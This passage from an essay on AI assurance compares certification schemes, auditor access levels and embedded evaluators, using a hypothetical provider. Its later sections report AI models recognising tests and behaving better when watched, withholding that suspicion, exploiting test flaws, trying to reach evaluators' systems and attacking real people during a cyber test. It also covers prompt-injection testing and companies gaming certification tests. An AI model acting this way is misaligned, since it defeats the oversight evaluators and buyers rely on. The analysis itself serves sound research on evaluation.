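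4. **Test results and records of fixes.** The auditor examines what the red teams found and whether Marlow improved its checks in response.
5. **Measurements.** The auditor looks for figures that show how well Marlow detects and stops attacks over time.
6. **Records of reviews.** The auditor confirms that Marlow reassesses and updates its checks.

This goes well beyond asking whether Marlow has a filter, since an auditor who follows the fourth and fifth steps will see evidence of how the model behaves under attack. But Marlow can produce all of that evidence itself, because no step requires the auditor to send the model a disguised request. The control also sets no limit on how many attacks may succeed, so Marlow might meet it with a filter that missed a third of them.

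A separate control requires independent assessments at least once a year. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to look for SOC 2, ISO 27001 or ISO 42001 reports and to confirm that they cover the places where the provider trains and runs its models. Checking the scope is valuable, but the reports need not contain any attack results. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* recommends that the yearly assessments include adversarial testing "where applicable", so a provider could argue that the recommendation doesn't apply to it.

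Companies use the STAR for AI programme to show how they measure up to the matrix. At the first level, a company answers a questionnaire about its own controls, and the Alliance publishes the answers in a public registry. The next level adds an outside assessment and builds on ISO 42001 certification. A buyer who finds Marlow in the registry should check the level, because a first-level entry is based on Marlow's own answers.

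### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | Subject | Criteria | Does anyone test the model's behaviour? | Frequency | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | A service company's controls | AICPA's Trust Services Criteria | Only if the company lists such a test as a control | Usually yearly | Usually only that a report exists |
| ISO 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | The ISO standard | Not for the certificate | Three-year certificate with yearly checks | The certificate and its scope |
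| AIUC-1 | A named agent | AIUC's requirements | Yes, AIUC does | Yearly audit, tests at least quarterly | The requirements and who holds a certificate |
| AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI | A company's AI controls | 247 control objectives | The company does, and an auditor reads the results | Independent assessment at least yearly | Questionnaire answers in the registry |

Of the four, only AIUC-1 requires an outsider to attack the product before the company gets its certificate. It is also the least similar to Marlow's situation.

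### Applications and the models beneath them

Besides itself, KPMG names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as certificate holders. These four companies are known for customer service, legal and programming tools rather than for general-purpose models. The distinction matters most for dangerous misuse, because the main evidence for AIUC-1's two requirements on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction is the model developer's own test results. AIUC lists filters and monitoring by the agent's maker only as optional additions. If a company built an agent on Marlow's model, its certificate would rest partly on Marlow's own tests of the requests that outsiders most want checked.

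AIUC replies that testing a model alone cannot show whether a particular deployment is safe, because that also depends on the agent's instructions, the tools it can use, the records it can open and the actions that need human approval. This is a good answer for a hospital buying an agent, since a secure model could still leak a patient's letter if someone gave the agent access to the wrong database. The answer does not help a government that wants to know whether Marlow's model would assist in a cyberattack. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC accepts that model and deployment assessments cannot replace each other, and calls for better disclosure and shared assurance at the model-provider level.

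### Learning the test

A company that knows which attacks it will face can block those without blocking similar ones. The order of work under AIUC-1 gives some reason to worry about this. Schellman explains in an article on the Cloud Security Alliance website that AIUC first helps the applicant fix gaps in its policies and technology, then runs the attack tests before the full audit. After each round of testing, the company learns where it failed. Some of its repairs will make the agent safer, but others may only improve its test results.

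AIUC's supporters point to the quarterly schedule and to ElevenLabs' statement that the simulations change as researchers discover new threats. New simulations should catch a company that blocked only last quarter's wording. They are less useful against attacks disguised in ways nobody has reported yet, because AIUC builds its simulations from past incidents. Buyers would learn more if AIUC reported results on new attacks separately from results on attacks the company had seen before. Much worse results on the new attacks would suggest that the company had learned to block the specific attacks in earlier tests.

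### Insurance and conflicts of interest

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser, citing criticism by Zack Korman, compares this with credit rating agencies, whose fees from the companies they rated contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC gains when more companies earn certificates and buy policies, so it has a reason to make the standard achievable. Its role in accrediting auditors adds to the concern. A separate accreditation body checks ISO 42001 certifiers, whereas Sensiba earned its full AIUC-1 accreditation by carrying out an audit while AIUC watched.

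AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if agents they had certified caused large losses. The strength of this argument depends on who pays the claims. According to *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by the AI security testing company Mindgard, AIUC earns a commission on policies from a partner insurer and a further contingent commission. Insurers commonly base contingent commissions on the volume or profitability of the business. A commission that shrinks when claims rise would give AIUC a reason to test strictly, though a weaker one than if it paid the claims itself. A commission based on volume would encourage it to certify more agents.

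In its submission, AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods can create "correlated false confidence". The warning applies to AIUC's own scheme, because if its simulations all miss the same kind of attack, every agent it certifies could have the same weakness. An insurer that relied on those results could then face claims from many customers at once.

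## The case for auditors with deep access to the company

AIUC's certificates for agents rest partly on what model developers report about their own tests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine those developers directly. They argue that nobody can fully trust an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model unless an auditor has also examined that model. They also argue that examining a model properly requires examining the company that made it.

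A company like Marlow could cause harm through a model it never sells, the way its engineers connect parts that are safe on their own, or a manager's decision to release a model too early. Customers see almost none of this. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators could usually do little more than send a model inputs and read its outputs. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to have non-public information about a company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions.

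Hardware is on the list because training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing. If Marlow can account for only 80% of what its machines did last year, it may not fully understand its own activities, or it may be hiding a model. Information about decisions helps an auditor judge the other evidence, because a safety report deserves more suspicion if the bonuses of the team that wrote it depend on the release date.

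Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in wider access. Their argument depends mostly on whether narrower checks mislead people.

### How a correct finding can mislead

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole company from an examination of only one part. The finding about that part may still be correct.

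One way to make this error is to audit only the lowest-risk system. Marlow's public chat product might have good filters and close monitoring, while its researchers use an unfiltered version that can change the company's own code. Marlow might also have placed a specially tuned copy in a customer's data centre. A favourable report on the chat product would be accurate, but readers would learn nothing from it about the riskier systems.

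Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. Suppose the hospital's assistant has one component that can read patient letters but can't send anything, and another that can send emails but can't open records. Separate tests might find little wrong with either. Once an engineer connects them, a misleading instruction in an incoming letter might cause the assistant to email another patient's records to a stranger. Testing components separately can also make a company look worse than it is, because strong controls may keep the risk low even if the model behaves badly without them.

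A company that guards its product well may also fail to protect its trade secrets. Marlow might verify every customer's identity and watch for abuse, yet keep its model weights on a poorly protected server. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without Marlow's filters. An audit of the public service could miss this weakness. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have already lost research secrets to theft. They also describe a fourth error, configuration drift, in which a company changes its settings after the audit.

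Readers who check scope statements know not to apply a finding about one product to a company's other systems. But they can't learn from a scope statement whether those other systems are dangerous, and only someone with access to the systems can find out.

### Four levels of assurance

Examining a whole company is expensive, and not every decision needs the same confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much a reader can rely on an audit's conclusion. The levels don't measure how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that Marlow's safeguards are poor.

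| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | Estimated cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks to a few months | One system through its API, with filters on or off, and some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internals of important systems, sample logs, decision records, past incidents, and staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
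| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their weights and training data, and any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, with inspections at short notice and tests of the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The authors call the cost estimates very uncertain, and the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that significant investment would begin soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for companies at or near the leading edge of AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

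At **AAL-1**, the auditor runs private tests for dangerous capabilities, makes a limited attempt to defeat the safeguards, reads documents and interviews a few key staff. Testing with the filters off shows what users might get if the filters failed. In the paper's example, the auditor tests a system for three weeks and finds no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This finding resembles an accountant's limited assurance conclusion.

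An AAL-1 audit can expose basic failures in safeguards, dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. It can miss dangerous abilities that take more skill to bring out. The auditor must also take the company's word for much of what happens outside the system under test.

At **AAL-2**, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers directly. It repeats some of the company's tests, attacks the safeguards more thoroughly, and compares written policies with decision records and what staff say. It also looks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, and uses statistical signatures to check that customers are getting the model under audit.

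In the example conclusion for this level, the auditor has reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure for one deployment. Such an audit can catch carelessness and selective reporting of good results, but it could miss a problem outside the sample or a model that the company had hidden.

At AAL-3, a lead auditor stays with the company for years, brings in specialists, and can examine anything that causes concern. The auditor reviews major decisions as the company makes them, while software monitors the models for changes in behaviour. Detailed records of computing use let the auditor conclude, for example, that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. The auditor should detect most concealment, though a company might still evade detection by tampering with the monitoring equipment or colluding with others.

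**AAL-4** is the level for situations in which the auditor has to assume that the company is trying to cheat. Several teams work independently, inspectors visit at short notice, and engineers take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Employees can earn rewards for reporting hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues suggest that such audits might eventually verify an AI agreement between the United States and China, though a completely new method of evasion could still defeat them.

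For Marlow's three claims, the levels would provide roughly this evidence:

| Level | "We encrypt prompts and log access" | "Our safeguards block disguised harmful requests" | "We release no model without a safety review" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly Marlow's own statements and documents | A few weeks of outside attacks on one system | Documents about the review of that system |
| AAL-2 | Direct checks on a sample of systems | Months of attacks, plus a repeat of some of Marlow's tests | Decision records and staff accounts for a sample of releases |
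| AAL-3 | Direct checks on all important systems over several years | Continuing tests of Marlow's models, with full access to their internals | Observation of release decisions, plus computing records that could reveal a large unlisted model |
| AAL-4 | Evidence that should hold up even if Marlow tries to falsify its logs | Strong evidence that Marlow runs no secret version without safeguards | Strong evidence that Marlow has not hidden a model to avoid review |

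Deeper access helps most with the conduct claim, because computing records might reveal a model that Marlow left off its list of releases. For the infrastructure claim, the hospital would probably learn more from a SOC 2 Type 2 report than from an AAL-1 audit. The behaviour claim remains difficult to verify at every level of access, because auditors cannot examine disguises that attackers have not yet invented.

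Deeper access can change how an evaluator interprets a behaviour test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to sandbag (deliberately underperform) by letting it understand that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly. But Apollo could also read its reasoning traces, the text it produced while working, and found moderate or stronger signs in 52% of the samples that the model recognised it was being tested for alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). An evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed this reason to be cautious about the result.

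### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced an agreement with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. It will evaluate and attack models, test their safeguards, and assess their alignment.

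Anthropic promises embedded evaluators access "comparable to an employee's". They should be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about how Anthropic builds and deploys them, and speak directly to staff. An evaluator with that access could examine all three of Marlow's claims. It would help most with the conduct claim, because an evaluator who hears about a planned release in the office doesn't have to wait for the company to list it.

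Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over the next five years, an average of at least $200 million a year each. That is far more than Brundage and colleagues' estimate for even the most demanding audit. But building capacity could include much more than funding one team at Anthropic, and the companies have stated an expectation rather than a binding commitment.

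Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. There is also no settled way to pay for their work. Anthropic will fund Accenture directly for now, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, although it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* notes that the two companies already do business together. This relationship has added to doubts about Accenture's independence.

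News reports of the agreement gave no start date. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that the agreement was not exclusive and that Anthropic would name more evaluators within weeks. Anthropic named METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees received office space, company hardware, and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have.

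METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can request redactions only in limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, and METR can tell readers whether it considers a redaction justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes these terms as the top tier of three. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can still publish without approval. Organisations in the bottom tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

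METR was the only evaluator in the top tier in mid-October, which suggests that Accenture had not yet received the access Anthropic had announced a month earlier. METR published a report on Anthropic in November, but Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the work behind it had begun well before the embedded evaluation programme and was separate from it (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

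OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations will be able to use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including unreleased models and training data, but the terms are narrower than Altman's promise suggested.

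Apollo, for example, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can withhold information from them for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and it chooses which staff they can speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

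The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, objects that none of the assessments addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If that is right, the assessments could produce good evidence about how OpenAI's models behave and how well the company monitors them, but leave a claim like Marlow's third largely unexamined. "Embedded" describes where evaluators work, so a buyer still has to find out what they can examine and publish.

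### The companies' reservations

Leading AI companies accept a role for outside assessors, but they want more control over it than Brundage and colleagues would allow. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sets out their common position. It describes three uses for outside assessors: confirming a developer's work, testing a model by different methods, and supplying expertise or capacity that the developer lacks. The Forum holds that outside assessment can add to internal safety work but cannot replace it.

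The Forum describes developers as deciding when to engage assessors, and how deeply, by how useful they expect the results to be. Its report deals mainly with models and their safeguards, and explicitly excludes broader AI auditing. Under this approach, Marlow could invite an expert to attack its newest model without showing anyone how it decides on releases.

The Forum has practical reasons for caution. Few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. Repeating a developer's tests in full takes substantial time and computing power. It may also be impossible if the tests reveal sensitive capabilities, depend on trade secrets, or run on infrastructure that the developer can't share securely.

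OpenAI's playbook adds little to these objections. It is mainly advice on designing and reporting tests, and its only mention of secrecy is in a request for detailed reports "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". Some of its examples do show how an inexperienced auditor could easily get a badly wrong answer, even with excellent access. METR's initial results for GPT-5.4 suggested that it could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after human reviewers discounted successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the tests. In a cyberattack test by the UK AI Security Institute, letting models process ten times as much text improved their performance by up to 59%.

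Companies also fear that evaluators working inside them could take their secrets to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Publication carries a similar risk. McCandlish defended Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's November report, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

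These concerns are reasonable, but they also suit the companies, since secrecy that protects trade secrets can also hide embarrassing results. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies in other industries already share sensitive information, under strict rules, with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. They propose that AI auditors, like financial auditors, should draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

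### Secure access and how far it has been tried

The simplest protection is to keep the information on the company's premises. Marlow could give auditors monitored laptops that they may not take home. It could also divide the work so that one auditor sees the weights and another sees the release records, which would limit what any one person could leak. Companies discussing a merger similarly use "clean teams", small groups who examine confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest.

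In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) give a more detailed plan for deciding which protections an audit needs. Their matrix maps six types of access, from ordinary queries to training data and model internals, against seven security risks. The risks include theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen passwords, and access that continues after the evaluator has finished. For each risk, they suggest protections and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible for them.

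Marlow could use the matrix to distinguish more dangerous kinds of access from less dangerous ones. An auditor reading release minutes doesn't need a copy of the weights, and one who does need the weights for two weeks shouldn't still have them after a month. Hurel and colleagues developed the framework through three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, with support from Google. It is a considered proposal, but not evidence that the protections work in a real audit.

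A more technical approach uses secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer chip that keep data hidden even from the machine's operator. Marlow could put its model in an enclave and the auditor could add the test questions. The auditor would receive the agreed results without being able to copy the model, and Marlow would not see the questions, which would make it harder for Marlow to prepare for the next test. OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, has tried the method with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use, according to Brundage and colleagues.

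On-site access has had a more realistic trial. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI provided escorts and devices that stayed on the premises. Six METR employees now have broader access at Anthropic, so companies can admit small teams without handing over copies of everything. The pilot and the first month or two at Anthropic are too short to show how well the protections would work over the years an AAL-3 audit would take.

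Locked-down laptops and secure enclaves do not increase the number of qualified auditors, and they make each audit more expensive. They also protect information only while the auditor is working. At the end of the OpenAI pilot, the company received a 61-page report and the public a broad summary. CNA reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary and that the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. If Marlow agreed the same terms with its auditors, the hospital would have to base its decision on the summary.

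## The case that assurance promises more than it can show

Sceptics doubt that the hospital would learn much more from the auditors' full report than from the summary. They argue that even auditors with complete access depend on tests that poorly predict how a model will later behave, and that a report or certificate can make a buyer more confident than the evidence justifies. Several people who make parts of this case evaluate AI models professionally.

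### How far test results carry over

Evaluators typically give a model a set of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is "very difficult" to make sure that the results reveal much beyond the test's particular settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, says people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She expects results to vary more as evaluators move from a single model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together.

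Suppose a tester sends Marlow's model 1,000 disguised requests, all in English and each in a fresh conversation, and ten succeed. The hospital's assistant runs on the same model, but it reads long records in several languages, follows the hospital's own instructions and can search a database. Any of these differences might raise or lower the success rate, and the hospital cannot tell which from the tester's 1% result.

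A score may also reflect something other than the ability the tester meant to measure. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) accidentally set up a cyberattack test that no model could solve. The model under test tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to reach the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert. A less conspicuous shortcut might have been counted as a success. Evaluators also have little time to catch such errors. SecureBio disclosed that it had four business days to assess OpenAI's Astra model, although a voluntary standard among evaluators says that independent work often needs at least 20.

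An assessment can also cover the wrong risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most consequential ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. Similarly, if a law required Marlow to test only whether its model helps with weapons, Marlow could pass every test and still sell a model that leaks patient letters.

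Defenders of testing reply that imperfect evidence can be better than none. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence about safety. Independent tests also find large differences between products. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the AI safety company Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that models had to process. Within 15 attacks, it compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and an open model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time. A hospital choosing between the two would not need exact figures, because a gap that wide would probably hold in a different setting.

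The reply is much weaker when someone needs the figure itself. An insurer that budgeted $10,000 for losses because 1% of test attacks succeeded would pay $40,000 if real attackers succeeded 4% of the time. A certificate that states a maximum attack success rate has the same weakness.

In a study published in November, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test with how often they did so in similar real situations, drawn from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Yet models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains. A buyer could therefore have used the scores to compare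 the models, but not to predict how often each would respect warnings in real use. The sample was small and the matching was approximate, so the size of the gap may not apply to other tests.

### Models that recognise a test

The models' reasoning may explain that gap. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, they wrote that someone was evaluating them, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use. Their guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. Models that correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with only 22.8% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The second group may have taken the genuine warnings for a trick.

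Newer models are better at recognising tests. OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. People may also find it harder to catch a model that behaves differently outside a test. UK AISI tested unreleased models and found that several of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving model are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

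An evaluator cannot count on a model to disclose that it suspects it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites earlier UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for its predecessor.

The 80% figure does not show how often the model behaved differently when it suspected a test, or how often it mistakes real use for a test. If it also took 80% of ordinary conversations for tests, its suspicion could hardly explain a difference between its behaviour in tests and in real use. The figure may not apply to tests of Marlow's safeguards either. In those tests, someone plays a hostile customer and tries to obtain a forbidden answer, which a model might find easier or harder to recognise as a test.

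There is less evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test, but one experiment suggests that some do. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

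According to Anthropic, reviewers with tools for reading a model's internal state judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent model, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

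Some evaluators have declined to draw conclusions, as an accountant does by issuing a disclaimer when there is too little evidence to support an opinion. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research saw so much test awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

When a model suspects it is being tested, that weakens a good result more than a bad one. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cyberattack test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said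 an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model suspects a simulation. Good behaviour under the same suspicion gives much less reason for confidence.

On Marlow's behaviour claim, defenders can reply that many safeguards do not depend on the model's cooperation. Suppose a tester sends 10,000 disguised harmful requests. An input filter, a separate program that reads each request before the model does, blocks 9,500 of them. The model refuses another 480, leaving 20 harmful answers, or 0.2% of requests. If the model recognised the test, and in ordinary use would refuse only 250 of the 500 requests that reach it, the true rate would be 2.5%. That is more than twelve times the measured rate, but the filter would still block 95% of the requests.

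This reply holds well for input filters, at least simple ones that cannot recognise a test. It does not hold for refusals, which are the model's own behaviour. It holds only partly for output filters, because a model that refuses during a test leaves them little harmful text to catch. A tester can get round this by giving the output filter harmful text from another source. An assurer who reports only the combined 0.2% hides these differences, so the hospital should ask for a separate result for each safeguard.

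Testing the refusals is harder. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants evaluators to sample a model's behaviour when it has no cues that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, counters that random samples of real use do not help anticipate new problems. Both spoke to Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026). Both are probably right, because samples of real use can show whether a test result holds in practice, but only a test can include attacks that no customer has tried yet.

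### Whether findings change anything

The sceptics' harshest charge is that audits are public relations, in which a company invites an evaluator, publishes a reassuring sentence and carries on as before. The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluation organisations assume companies may proceed until an outsider demonstrates a danger, which puts the burden of proof on the public. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) adds that leading companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays for it, what the public sees, and how people interpret the results.

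If the charge is right, outside findings should lead to few visible changes. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper et al., 2026) looked for such changes. It drew on 449 evaluation reports on leading AI models, published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The study classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met its criteria for significant risk.

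The researchers then searched public records for the companies' responses. They counted a response only if it was a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company explicitly credited the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. The study documented some use in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

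Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of warnings for which the study recorded no response. If a tester told Marlow about a gap in its filter and Marlow repaired it without crediting anyone, the study would record no response. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about security repairs. But the hospital cannot tell a silent repair from no repair, and assurance exists to inform people in the hospital's position. The study therefore moderately supports the public relations charge. It shows that outsiders usually cannot confirm that an evaluation made a model safer, but it does not show how often evaluations did so.

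The burden-of-proof objection is about the rules that surround an audit. A regulator could forbid a release until an assurer had reached a favourable conclusion, and the company would then have to prove its case. Casper and his co-authors make a related proposal, based on a comparison of AI evaluation with the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal mechanisms that would give evaluators access, make companies respond to findings and fix problems, and have someone verify the repairs.

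### The website trust seals

Website privacy seals show what can happen when companies earn a seal too easily. In the late 1990s, websites began displaying seals from private certifiers such as TRUSTe to reassure visitors about privacy. TRUSTe's founding companies preferred private certification to the regulation that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was threatening, and in 1999 the FTC endorsed the private approach.

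*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether the seals identified better sites. A seal can raise a rational visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites obtain it at a higher rate than untrustworthy ones. For example, if 40 of 80 honest sites and 15 of 20 dishonest sites have a seal, a site picked at random has an 80% chance of being honest (80 out of 100), but a sealed site picked at random has a 73% chance (40 out of 55). Economists call it adverse selection when the worst candidates have the most to gain from a seal and the certifier fails to keep them out.

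Edelman used data on real sites from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites, entered a new email address in each web form, and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also installed each site's downloads on an isolated virtual computer to look for spyware. Edelman compared the results for about half a million popular sites with the certifiers' membership lists from January 2006.

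| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Certified sites tended to be more complex, which gave them more ways to fail, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or email sign-up forms. The difference remained statistically significant.

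The study has weaknesses. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed, and SiteAdvisor measured things that TRUSTe's rules did not restrict, including email volume. A site could send its visitors far too many messages and still keep every promise TRUSTe had checked. Edelman answers that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. A buyer makes the same mistake by taking an ISO 42001 certificate as evidence about disguised requests.

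TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion. It called its process rigorous and reported that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. But in 2015 the FTC approved a settlement of its complaint that, between 2006 and 2013, TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly recertifications it had promised.

Defenders of certification reply that TRUSTe failed because its standards were lax and its failures rarely had public consequences. Edelman gives good evidence for this. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. BBBOnLine, a rival certifier with stricter entry rules, had a much smaller share of bad sites.

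The reply is right about what went wrong at TRUSTe, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that strict seals work. Three BBBOnLine-certified sites were bad, compared with about seven in an average group of that size, and the difference was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine's stricter checks were also slow. It had issued only 631 certificates and developed a backlog, and it later closed the privacy programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

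AI certificates that require repeated attack tests are stricter than TRUSTe's seal was, but a certifier's record of rejecting applicants and requiring changes is not sufficient evidence of strictness. TRUSTe could cite both, yet its members did worse than other sites. Buyers would learn more by comparing certified and uncertified AI products in attack tests that the certifier neither designed nor ran.

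## Why fixed controls fit probabilistic models poorly

TRUSTe misled visitors partly by skipping checks it had promised to make. An auditor who makes every check can still mislead the hospital about Marlow's model, because the usual tests of a control rest on assumptions that hold for a payroll program or a clerk but not for a language model. These tests work for fixed controls, which are rules that a person or a program either followed or didn't, such as "Marlow closes leavers' accounts within three days".

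### How auditors test a fixed control

Suppose Marlow has a program that closes a leaver's account as soon as the personnel department records the departure. The auditor can enter one departure, watch the account close, and expect the program to do the same for the next 400, so repeating the test would add little. This reasoning appears in AUASB's *ASA 330 The Auditor's Responses to Assessed Risks* (2021), Australia's version of the international standard on testing controls. Because of the "inherent consistency of IT processing", an automated control should keep working the same way until somebody changes the program or the files and tables it uses.

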